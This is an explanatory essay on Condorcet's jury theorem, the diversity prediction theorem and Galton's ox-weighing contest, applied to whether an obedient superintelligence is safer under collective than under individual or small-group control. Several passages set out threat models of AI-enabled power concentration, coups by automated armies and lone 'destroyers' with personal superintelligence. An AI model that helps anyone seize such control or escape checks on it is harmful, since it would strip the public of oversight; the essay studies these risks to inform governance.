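# Jury Theorems, the Wisdom of Crowds and the Case for Collective Control of Superintelligence

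## The argument for collective control and its premises

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how often a voting group reaches the correct decision. The best known is Condorcet's jury theorem, from eighteenth-century France. It shows that if each voter is right somewhat more often than wrong, and the voters' mistakes are unrelated, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. "The wisdom of crowds" is a looser name for effects of this kind, such as the tendency of the average of many guesses to be closer to the truth than a typical single guess. Political theorists use these results to defend democracy. Some writers now apply them to artificial intelligence, including superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

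The argument for collective control assumes that engineers have built a superintelligence that faithfully carries out the decisions of its controller, the person or body in charge of it. Whether anyone can build an obedient superintelligence is a separate, unsolved problem. The controller could be one person, a small group such as a company's board, a state, or an electorate of millions. The argument's conclusion is that the world would be safer with many people in charge than with one or a few.

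### Why the spread of outcomes matters

Most political mistakes can be repaired because voters, courts or rivals can remove the people who made them, but control of a superintelligence might end that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes ways AI could concentrate power, such as automated armies that make coups easier, and says that in the extreme case a single country, company or person could hold almost all global power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that any group controlling a superintelligence would be strong enough to ignore political checks and balances. Such a group's decisions, good or bad, could stand for a very long time.

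When nobody can undo a decision, the spread of possible results matters as well as their average. Suppose two bus routes to the same station both average 20 minutes, but one takes either 19 or 21 minutes and the other takes either 5 or 35. Variance measures this spread by squaring each trip's distance from the average and averaging the squares. It is 1 for the steady route and 225 for the erratic one. Someone who commutes every day spends about the same total time on either route. Someone who travels once, to catch a train that leaves in 25 minutes, should take the steady one.

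A decision about superintelligence may resemble the single trip. When people can reverse their choices, they drop the bad results and keep the good ones, so a wide spread of results does little harm and can even help, as it does in scientific research. But they are stuck with the bad results of a choice they cannot reverse. *Claude's constitution*, the AI company Anthropic's January 2026 account of how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction when it says that humanity does not have to get the whole transition to powerful AI right but does have to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

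Irreversibility alone does not justify caution, though. Someone who thinks that a gain above the average fully makes up for an equal loss below it has no reason to accept a lower average in exchange for a narrower spread of outcomes, even on a single draw. The case for caution also requires the judgement that falling from a decent future to a ruined one matters more than rising from a decent future to an excellent one. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought (a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI), leaves this judgement out of its models and assumes that value increases linearly with resources. The essay acknowledges that if value does have diminishing returns, the case for spreading power would probably be stronger.

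### Joint decisions and private ownership

"Sharing" superintelligence can mean two quite different arrangements. In one, collective control, many people make a joint decision that governs a single AI or sets the rules for all AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses "collective control" for group decisions at every stage of building and running an AI system, starting with whether anyone should build it for a given purpose.

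Anthropic has tried something like this on a small scale. The company gathered statements from members of the public about how an AI should behave, kept those that drew enough agreement, and trained a small language model on the result. It excluded "AI should not give advice" because few people agreed with it. It also excluded a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that ranked individual liberty above collective welfare, because groups of participants with different outlooks split over them, so the process produced no rule on that question.

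Under individual possession, each person has a powerful AI and can act with it alone. Mark Zuckerberg described this arrangement in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement of July 2025. Everyone would have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with an approach he attributed to others in the industry, who would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. His account includes no voting, and the only limit he mentions is Meta's own care over what it releases openly.

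A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two arrangements are. Forethought's essay considers "destroyers", people who would wreck a great deal of value if they could do so unaided, and the author's self-described wild guess is that they make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million of the population. Take one in a million. If a thousand people, picked at random, each hold an AI capable of such destruction, the chance that at least one of them is a destroyer is about 0.1 per cent. With a million holders it is about 63 per cent, and with ten million it is close to certainty. Now put the same million people in an electorate that controls one AI. They include about one destroyer, who has one vote. (Forethought's author thinks it somewhat unlikely that a lone actor could do so much damage, which would soften the contrast.)

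Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, raises the same worry about private ownership. If many people each hold an AI that can invent weapons or build stronger AI, he expects the most vicious of them to determine the outcome, and he thinks stopping them would take surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power again. He concludes that a single ruler would be less dangerous than widespread private ownership. But he also thinks that a small cooperative group is probably safer than one person, and that a group under democratic direction is much better still. His argument against private ownership therefore doesn't count against collective control. Jury theorems don't support private ownership either, because they apply to people who pool their judgements into one decision.

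Company leaders who call for widely shared superintelligence mostly mean that many people should possess it. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wanted superintelligence to be "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He also hoped to "harness the collective will and wisdom of people", which sounds like an appeal to the wisdom of crowds, but the mechanism he described is trial and error by a great many users. He expected that people would make many mistakes, that some things would go badly wrong, and that society would learn and adapt. This is a reasonable account of how markets and open societies improve, but it works only while the mistakes are survivable. He mentioned joint decision only once, when he said that society has to set the broad bounds within which users are free. He left the definition of "collective alignment"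 to a conversation that he hoped would start soon.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, comes closer to collective control. They called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and wanted people around the world to "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults", though they said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Each user would have a good deal of control within those bounds.

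*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps both wide access and democratic control. It contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". OpenAI's stated goal is to put general AI into as many hands as possible, with democratic processes for key decisions as an addition. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) read the statement as a promise of access for everyone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that this logic would let OpenAI remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralisation, and that it was unclear how the democratic processes would work. All these texts describe private use within limits that the public sets, so results about voting apply only to setting those limits.

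### Two claims about larger groups

The argument for collective control contains two claims that people often treat as one. The accuracy claim is that larger groups more often choose the correct or better option. The dampening claim is that larger groups produce fewer extreme outcomes, whether or not they are more often right.

The accuracy claim is about probability, which is easiest to read as a long-run share. When a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, it should rain about six times in ten. A voter's competence is likewise the probability of picking the correct option. In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the claim general, arguing that "more is bound to be smarter" to the extent that extra members bring different ways of thinking, and if other things, such as the effort of communicating, stay equal. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications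 for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, report that people who want the public to settle an AI's norms typically cite Condorcet's theorem when they argue that the public would settle them more correctly than experts.

Herd briefly states the dampening claim for superintelligence in a footnote to his essay. He writes that if the AI were built so that no member of a small controlling group could gain from a power struggle, roughly averaging the members' desires would remove most of the risk of truly horrible values prevailing. The group need not be wise for this to work, as long as horrible values are uncommon and averaging dilutes them.

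One of Forethought's toy models illustrates how dampening can occur without any gain in accuracy. Most holders of power in the model care little about distant galaxies. About one in 10,000 wants to fill them with the most valuable kinds of life, and an equal number want the same space for something incompatible. These two types divide the distant resources according to their numbers. With very few holders of power, each newcomer raises the expected value of the future, because the newcomer might be the only one who wants anything good out there. Once there are enough holders for both types to be present, further newcomers don't change the expected value and only pull the actual split closer to half and half. The model involves dividing resources rather than voting, but a vote that averages preferences would have the same arithmetic.

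Few authors state the whole argument for collective control of superintelligence. Herd remarks that careful analysis of who should control it is scarce. Steingrüber and Baum discuss norms for AI systems in general and devote one page to the jury theorem. Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework for collective choices about AI but say explicitly that they propose no institutions. The premises below are therefore partly reconstructed from these works and the mathematics they cite.

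### Six premises

| Premise | Does the accuracy claim need it? | Does the dampening claim need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question has a correct answer | Yes | No |
| Voters are competent: each is more likely to pick the correct option than the wrong one | Yes | No |
| Voters' errors are independent enough | Yes | Yes, and the same goes for their wishes |
| Voters vote sincerely, for the option that their own information favours | Yes | Depends on the voting rule |
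| The voting rule moderates extremes | No | Yes |
| Moderation is desirable | No | Yes, if dampening is to count in favour of collective control |

The accuracy claim requires a correct answer for the majority to find. Steingrüber and Baum find this awkward, because one motive for asking the public what an AI should value is doubt that values have an objective truth, yet defending the public's answer with Condorcet's theorem assumes that they do. The dampening claim does not need this assumption, because people can agree that an outcome is extreme, meaning far from what almost everyone wants, without agreeing that any outcome is correct.

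The accuracy claim depends on competence because larger numbers magnify whatever tendency the voters have. If each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a bigger electorate is more reliably wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that supporters of rule by experts can also use the theorem, by having a panel of specialists vote. The public's size gives it an advantage only if its members are competent enough on the question to make up for the specialists' greater individual competence. The dampening claim can partly hold even when voters are incompetent, since a badly informed electorate may still avoid wild swings and settle predictably on a poor choice.

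Independence concerns correlation, the tendency of two things to occur together. Two colleagues who commute separately, one by bicycle and one by car, are late on different days. Two who take the same train are late on the same days, so anyone who knows that one is late can infer that the other is too. Similarly, voters who rely on the same source of information may make the same mistakes. The accuracy claim needs the independence premise because a million such voters may provide far fewer than a million separate checks on an error.

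The dampening claim also requires independence, because an average can cancel out only the peculiarities that its members do not share. Forethought's author warns that people who seize power together, such as employees of one AI laboratory, are likely to form a close-knit group with similar backgrounds, so ten of them might offer little more protection than one. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives the original condition as voters who are not influenced by one another or by any outside factor, and no electorate has ever met it. The argument therefore requires only that people be "independent enough", a phrase that mathematicians have had to make precise.

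The usual lists of the theorem's conditions omit sincere voting. *Bridging Dependence* lists equal competence, better-than-even reliability, independence, and a majority vote in which each person chooses exactly one of two options. The reliability condition covers sincerity implicitly, because it describes how people vote rather than what they believe. A voter may be convinced that a safeguard works and still vote against it to embarrass the party that proposed it. If enough people do so, the result will not reflect what the group knows.

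Insincere voting damages dampening more under some methods of combining votes than under others. Suppose five people decide how many hours an AI may act without human approval, and they ask for 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100. The mean is 29.2 hours, more than double what four of the five wanted. If the fifth person exaggerates and asks for 1,000, the mean jumps to 209.2. The median, the middle value when the requests are ranked, is 12 in both cases. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based rules for setting numerical thresholds because such rules limit the influence of outliers and strategic voters.

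Making a group larger does not by itself moderate its decisions, so a moderating rule has to be chosen. A straight vote between two drastic options offers no compromise, and 51 per cent of the voters can enact either one in full. This is not a problem for the accuracy claim, which needs a rule that follows the majority whatever it decides.

A rule that reliably moderates is worth having only if moderate outcomes are better than the alternatives. Averaging limits the influence of a would-be tyrant, but also that of the rare person with better judgment than everyone else. Forethought's one person in 10,000 with the best values would lose a majority vote, just as the destroyer would. The accuracy claim avoids this problem because an accurate electorate will choose the right answer even if it is radical.

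## Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics behind the accuracy claim originated in a book on the probability of majority decisions that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The book has a 191-page introduction and 304 pages of mathematics, and Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, counts it among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Condorcet thought it rational to accept the state's authority only if the community's judgement was more likely to be correct than one's own, so he needed to calculate how often a voting body is right.

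### The conditions and the two conclusions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem in its modern form, which has four conditions:

- There are two options. One is correct, and the vote has no influence on which one that is.
- Each person votes for one option and the majority wins. The number of voters, n, is odd, so ties cannot occur.
- Every voter has the same competence, p, and p is greater than one half.
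- The voters' judgements are independent of one another.

If all four hold, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority than a smaller one, and as the group grows without limit the probability of a correct majority approaches 1.

People often confuse the theorem's two conclusions, which the encyclopedia calls increasing reliability and infallibility. According to the encyclopedia, only increasing reliability is plausible for real groups, mainly because the same misleading evidence can reach all the voters. This difference matters for superintelligence. Increasing reliability is a reason to prefer a parliament to a committee of five, other things being equal, but only something close to infallibility would make anyone comfortable staking the future on a single vote, however many people took part.

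The requirement of equal competence can be relaxed. Feld and Grofman's *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* describes a generalisation that requires only the voters' average competence to be better than chance.

### Why the majority does better than its members

Siscoe's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* illustrates the effect with three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that the first two are right and the third is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.144 = 0.432. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. A majority is therefore right with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single voter.

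The same counting works for any odd number of voters. If exactly k of the n voters are right, there are C(n, k) ways to choose which k they are, and each way has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Adding up the cases in which k is a majority gives the probability of a correct result:

P(n) = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

To see why P(n) rises with n, suppose that 2m + 1 people have voted and two more arrive. Most of the time the newcomers make no difference. They rescue a wrong result if the correct option is one vote short, with m votes, and both of them vote for it. They spoil a right result if the correct option is ahead by one, with m + 1 votes, and both of them vote against it. Write q for 1 − p, the chance that a voter errs. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of a spoiling comes to

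P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(2m + 1, m) × (pq)ᵐ⁺¹ × (p − q)

which is positive whenever p is greater than q, that is, whenever voters are right more often than wrong. At a competence of 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which recovers the 0.648 above. Going from three to five adds another 0.035. Each further pair adds less than the pair before it, though the gains accumulate, and Siscoe puts a jury of 25 at 84.6 per cent.

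(A single extra voter adds nothing. If a coin toss settles ties, four voters at 0.6 are right exactly as often as three.)

As the group grows, the majority's chance of being correct approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers, the principle that the average of many independent trials settles close to its expected value. If each correct vote scores 1 and each incorrect vote scores 0, the average score is the share of correct votes. Its expected value is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/n, because the variances of independent votes add up and dividing the total by n divides its variance by n². The majority is wrong only if this share is one half or less, which is at least p − ½ below its expected value.

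How likely is that? Call the distance d and the probability of landing at least that far away r. Those cases alone contribute at least r × d² to the variance, so r cannot exceed the variance divided by d². The chance of a wrong majority is therefore at most

p(1 − p) / (n × (p − ½)²)

and this shrinks towards zero as n grows. Independence does the essential work here. If all the voters always made the same mistake at the same time, the variance of the share would stay at p(1 − p) no matter how many people voted, and the group would be no better than one of its members.

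The bound is enough for the proof, but it is loose. At a competence of 0.55 it is 99/n, which shows only that a group of 1,001 is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. The true figure is below 0.1 per cent. The table gives values calculated from the formula for P(n).

| Number of voters | Competence 0.49 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.55 | Competence 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
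| 3 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.633 | 0.753 |
| 101 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.844 | 0.979 |
| 1,001 | 0.263 | 0.737 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 10,001 | 0.023 | 0.977 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

A larger group can make up for weak competence, but the number of voters needed rises steeply as competence nears one half. About 100 voters at 0.60, 400 at 0.55 or 10,000 at 0.51 all produce a majority that is right roughly 98 per cent of the time. Halving the voters' margin over chance quadruples the number needed for the same reliability. A single adviser who is right nine times in ten is as reliable as a majority of about 4,100 voters at 0.51. National electorates are so large that, on these assumptions, even a tiny margin over chance would be enough to make the majority reliable.

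### When voters are more often wrong than right

In the column for 0.49, accuracy falls as the group grows. One voter is right 49 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 1,001 about 26 per cent, and a majority vote of 10,001 about 2 per cent. Someone who is right 49 per cent of the time is wrong 51 per cent of the time, so the theorem applies with the two options swapped, and a large group becomes almost certain to choose the wrong one. The best group size is then one. If each voter is right exactly half the time, so is the majority, whatever the size of the group.

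Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, calls jury theorems "two-edged" for this reason, although he defends majority voting. Condorcet was well aware of this and, according to Urken, repeatedly wrote that the competence of the voters matters more than any other feature of a voting system.

Voters can do worse than chance. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace described cases where an assembly knows little about the subject, the question calls for delicate reasoning, or the truth contradicts established prejudice. People who merely know nothing would guess and be right about half the time. Competence drops below one half when something pushes many people towards the same wrong answer.

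The size of the winning margin doesn't show whether average competence is above or below one half. Under the theorem's conditions, the vote in a large electorate divides roughly in proportion to competence. Goodin, a political philosopher, points out that a 60–40 result therefore fits an average competence of 0.60, with the majority right, and 0.40, with the majority wrong, equally well. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the vote, which is very hard to get when competence is close to one half. Telling 0.51 from 0.49 with reasonable confidence takes something like 10,000 independent judgements on comparable questions whose answers are now known.

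### More than two options

Most political choices have more than two possible answers. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which each person votes for one of several options and the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

Suppose voters choose independently among k options, one of which is correct, and the probability of choosing a given option is the same for every voter. The competence condition becomes that a voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. List and Goodin proved that the correct option is then more likely than any other to win, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

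Their proof that the correct option is the most likely to win works by pairing outcomes. For any division of the votes in which a wrong option wins, swapping its votes with those of the correct option gives a division in which the correct option wins. The swapped division is more probable because it gives more votes to the option that people are more likely to choose. In large electorates the correct option is almost certain to win, again because of the law of large numbers. If voters choose three options with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the actual shares settle close to those figures and the option with 40 per cent comes first.

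Voters can therefore be wrong most of the time and still produce a correct result. With five options, any competence above 20 per cent is enough for a large electorate, provided that mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong answers. If mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer, the electorate can fail even when each voter does better than random guessing. With three options, for example, if voters choose the correct one 35 per cent of the time but an attractive wrong one 45 per cent of the time, a large electorate will almost certainly choose that wrong one.

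List and Goodin calculated how fast the correct option's chances improve. In each row below, the correct option's probability comes first.

| Each voter's probabilities | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.358 | 0.489 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 0.965 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.987 | almost 1 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.873 | almost 1 |

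Eleven voters in the top row do worse than a single voter, who would be right 34 per cent of the time, because List and Goodin count a tie for first place as a failure and ties are common in small groups with several options. Even 1,001 such voters choose the correct option less than half the time, so the correct option can be more likely to win than any other and still be far from likely to win.

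Plurality voting uses only first choices, while other rules use each voter's full ranking. List and Goodin compared several of these rules. With 51 voters, each with a 40 per cent chance of favouring the correct option and a 30 per cent chance of favouring each of two others, the correct option won outright 67 per cent of the time under plurality, 74 per cent when it had to beat each rival in a head-to-head vote, and 76 per cent under the Coombs rule, which repeatedly removes the option that most people rank last. They concluded that all the usual rules identify the correct option about equally well once the electorate is reasonably large. The nine-point gap between plurality and Coombs is not trivial with 51 voters, but it closes as the number of voters grows.

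### A vote on a successor system

Suppose that an electorate controls a superintelligence and must vote either to deploy a more capable successor that engineers have designed or to keep the present system. Assume that one option really is better for people overall. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 people picks the better option 63 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 1,001 people does so 99.9 per cent of the time. With a million voters, the majority would almost always be right if each voter were right 51 per cent of the time, and almost always wrong if each were right 49 per cent of the time.

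These figures hold only if voters are competent both when the successor is good and when it is bad. Someone who votes for every new system is always right about the good ones and always wrong about the bad ones. If 60 per cent of proposed successors are good, that person is right 60 per cent of the time. An electorate of a million such people is also right only 60 per cent of the time. Their votes are not independent, because they are all wrong on the same occasions.

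Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem applies only to the options on the ballot, and somebody has to choose those. A majority that reliably picks the better of two options will still pick a terrible one if both are terrible. The list of options can also change the winner. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want to deploy now and 60 per cent want to wait, and waiting is correct. A ballot with two options produces the right answer. If the organisers split waiting into "wait one year" and "wait for independent tests", and 30 per cent choose each, deployment wins with 40 per cent. The voters' opinions haven't changed, but no form of waiting now meets List and Goodin's condition, and a bigger electorate makes the wrong result more certain. Head-to-head votes would fix this example, provided that everyone who wants to wait prefers either kind of waiting to deploying now. To handle several options,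 Hawthorne favours a sequence of two-way ballots, like the votes on amendments in a legislature.

The wording of the question matters even when there are only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a panel asked to judge whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, most experts will probably answer wrongly, since the evidence fits many nearby figures just as well. A ballot that set one detailed package of safeguards against every alternative would have the same problem. Questions can also be ambiguous. Some voters might take "Should we deploy the successor?" to be about safety while others take it to be about whether their own country would gain, so the two groups would be answering different questions.

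The theorem also treats all errors as equally bad, but voters on a successor can make two kinds of error, deploying a dangerous system and refusing a safe one. If 101 voters each have a competence of 0.55 in either case, simple majority rule produces each error about 16 per cent of the time. If deployment instead requires 61 "yes" votes, they approve only about one dangerous successor in 700, but they also refuse about 84 per cent of safe ones. When safe and dangerous successors are equally common, this stricter rule gives the right answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for simple majority. It is still the better rule if a wrongful deployment is more than about four and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and many people would put the ratio far higher.

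A group's accuracy can be a poor guide to how good its decisions are. The encyclopedia describes a more general approach that assigns a value to each option in each possible state of the world and judges the group by the average value of its decisions. A stricter voting rule also has a drawback. If each voter in a very large electorate has a 0.55 probability of being right, about 55 per cent would vote "yes" on a safe successor, which is below the required 60 per cent, so the electorate would almost never approve anything.

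How often the group votes also matters. A majority of 101 voters with a competence of 0.55 will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Over a hundred reversible decisions, they can expect to make about 16 mistakes, which they can correct, but if they vote once and cannot undo the result, the same error rate is the chance of a permanent mistake. Competence is also hard to estimate for a one-off vote, because it is a rate of success over some class of similar questions. The same person can be good at judging court cases in general and bad at those with convincing liars. Nobody has a record of past votes on deploying superintelligent successors, so any figure for p would have to come from questions that may not resemble this one.

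A "no" may not be final either. If the developers can ask again each year while a single "yes" settles the matter for good, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" grows with each vote. Suppose the successor stays dangerous and 101 voters with a competence of 0.55 judge it afresh each time. Over five annual votes, the chance that they approve it at least once is about 57 per cent. With 1,001 voters it is about 0.4 per cent.

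## The diversity prediction theorem and the claim that diversity beats ability

Condorcet's theorem is about choosing between fixed options, but many decisions set a quantity, such as how much electricity an AI may use. A group can set a quantity by averaging its members' proposals. The best-known demonstration of averaging comes from a cattle show.

### The weight of an ox

Visitors to the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8 per cent above the actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

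These figures still circulate, for instance in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), but they are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208. Galton's article gave only the median. When a reader asked about the mean, Galton calculated it as 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight.

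According to the worksheets, only one entrant guessed 1,197, and that guess ranked 353rd from the lowest. So 352 people guessed too low and 434, a majority, guessed too high. The mean was still right because the low guesses were further off on average than the high ones.

An exact hit is partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically land within two or three pounds of the value on which the crowd as a whole was centred. This does not explain why the crowd was centred on the truth. Galton thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that such competitions were popular in Cornwall and that he suspected most entrants were butchers,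 farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged meat weights for a living. If he was right, the ox is evidence about averaging the guesses of people who know the subject. It is also a single case, and *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the evidence for crowd wisdom consists of anecdotes like this one.

### Why the mean beats the average guesser

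Scott Page, a social scientist, gave the name "diversity prediction theorem" to a piece of algebra that applies to every set of guesses, good or bad. Write t for the true value, g for one person's guess and c for the mean of all the guesses. Each person's error splits into two parts:

g − t = (g − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(g − t)² = (g − c)² + 2(g − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Now average this over everyone in the group. The quantity c − t is the same for everybody, and the differences g − c average to zero, because the guesses above the mean exactly offset those below it. The middle term therefore vanishes, leaving

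average of (g − t)² = average of (g − c)² + (c − t)²

The first term on the right is the group's diversity, the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Rearranging gives the theorem:

squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average of the individuals' squared errors. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the diversity prediction theorem is a form of Pythagoras's theorem, with the average individual squared error as the square of the hypotenuse.

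Here are two groups of three people guessing a quantity whose true value is 100.

| Guesses | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Average individual squared error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 140 | 110 | 100 | 700 | 600 |
| 130, 140, 150 | 140 | 1,600 | 1,667 | 67 |

In the first group, the errors fall on both sides of 100 and largely cancel. In the second, everyone guesses too high, so the mean is almost as far off as the individual guesses. For the ox, the statistician Karl Pearson's figure of 61.9 pounds for the standard deviation of the guesses gives a diversity of about 3,830. Since the mean had no error, the average individual squared error was also about 3,830.

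### A ruler picked at random

The identity is the strongest formal support for the dampening claim. Suppose a group has to set some number that governs a superintelligence, and the harm grows with the square of the distance from the best setting. If one member, picked at random, sets the number alone, the expected harm is the average individual squared error. If the group uses the mean of its members' choices, the harm is lower by the diversity term. For the first group in the table, the harm is 100 with the mean and the expected harm is 700 with a random member. The result holds even if the members are incompetent or their errors are correlated.

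The theorem holds even without a correct answer, because the algebra works for any fixed number in place of t. Suppose t is 140, the number the most demanding member of the first group wants. If a randomly chosen member rules, the expected squared distance from 140 is (3,600 + 900 + 0)/3 = 1,500, while under the mean it is 900. The difference is again 600, as it would be for the other two members. So if everyone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, every member, including the most extreme, should prefer the mean to a lottery over who rules.

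By the same mathematics, if the controllers are independent draws from a population, the variance of the mean of their n proposals is the population's variance divided by n. Averaging the proposals of ten people removes 90 per cent of the variance expected from a single ruler, and averaging those of a hundred removes 99 per cent, so adding another million people can remove at most another 1 per cent. Anyone who prefers an electorate to a committee of a hundred therefore needs some further reason, such as doubt that the committee's members would be independent draws.

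Rulers also aren't chosen at random. If people who seize control of an AI tend to want more extreme things than most, a random ruler would do better on average than a real one, and the mean's advantage is greater than the identity suggests. If a good selection process picks someone unusually wise, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

### What the identity does not promise

The identity holds for inaccurate crowds as well as accurate ones. For the group that guessed 130, 140 and 150, the squared error of the mean is 67 lower than the members' average squared error, but the mean is still 40 units out. Even this small gain comes from squaring the errors. The members' absolute errors are 30, 40 and 50, which average 40, the same as the error of the mean. When everyone errs in the same direction, averaging does not bring the group any closer to the truth than its members are on average.

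The mean also need not beat the best member. At Plymouth the best entrant tied with the mean. If the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 110 and 150, the mean is 120 but the first person is right. A group that could reliably recognise such a person in advance would do better to follow them than to average.

A more tempting mistake is to treat individual error and diversity as independent, when both are calculated from the same guesses. Romaniega quotes Landemore as writing that one more unit of diversity cuts the crowd's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. That is a correct reading of the minus sign, but nobody can raise diversity by itself without already knowing the truth. If the guesses of 80, 110 and 140 spread out to 50, 110 and 170, diversity rises from 600 to 2,400, but the average individual error rises from 700 to 2,500 and the mean stays at 110. Adding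 a fourth guess to the original three can make the crowd more or less accurate. A guess of 70 moves the mean to exactly 100, while a guess of 300 increases diversity twelvefold but moves the mean to 157.5, with a squared error of 3,306. Someone who knew that the truth was 100 could raise diversity without raising anyone's individual error, for instance by moving a guess of 120 to 80.

Page made a related mistake in a lecture, saying that a crowd goes badly wrong only when its diversity is small. The group with the guess of 300 is a counterexample. Romaniega acknowledges that Page states the point correctly in a later book, where Page warns against picking a team for maximum diversity. Romaniega overcorrects, however, by stating as a general proposition that the average individual error, which is the upper limit on the crowd's error, cannot fall when diversity rises. But moving the guesses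 from 130, 140 and 150 to 80, 100 and 120 raises diversity from 67 to 267 and cuts the average individual error from 1,667 to 267. The identity implies only that average individual error can never be lower than diversity, so a large enough increase in diversity must eventually raise it.

### When averaging does harm

The mean's guaranteed advantage over a random ruler depends on using squared error, which treats an error of 40 as four times as bad as an error of 20. Suppose the best setting is 100 and two people propose 100 and 140. The mean is 120, an error of 20. A ruler chosen at random from the two has an equal chance of an error of 0 or 40, which also averages 20.

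| Harm from an error of size e | Mean of the two | Random ruler, on average |
|---|---|---|
| e² | 400 | 800 |
| e | 20 | 20 |
| √e | 4.47 | 3.16 |

With the square root, each additional unit of error does less harm than the one before, so the compromise gives up the chance of getting everything right and gains little in return. Some real problems are like this. For example, a bridge that stops a tenth of the way short of the far bank is hardly better than one that stops halfway. The mean is sure to do at least as well as a random ruler when each additional unit of error does at least as much harm as the one before. When additional units do less harm, averaging can still help if the errors fall on both sides of the truth. If the two people had proposed 80 and 120, the mean would be exactly right under any of these measures.

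Neither curve describes a catastrophe well, since beyond some point things can't get worse. Suppose instead that any setting more than 30 units from the best one is an irrecoverable disaster, and all disasters are equally bad. If four people propose 100 and one proposes 180, a random ruler causes disaster one time in five, but the mean is 116, which is safe. If two people propose 100 and two propose 180, the mean is 140 and disaster is certain, whereas a random ruler would avoid it half the time. The mean also reaches 140 if four people propose 100 and a fifth proposes 300, whether sincerely or as a deliberate exaggeration. So with this kind of harm, averaging protects people against dangerous proposals that are rare and not too extreme.

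The median would have stayed at 100 in the last case, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* rates it better overall than averaging. But the median's squared error can exceed the average individual squared error, while the mean's cannot. If the truth is 100 and the proposals are 100, 140 and 140, the median's squared error is 1,600 and the average individual squared error is 1,067. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* notes that the median is still guaranteed to be closer to the truth than the half of the guesses that lie on its far side from the truth.

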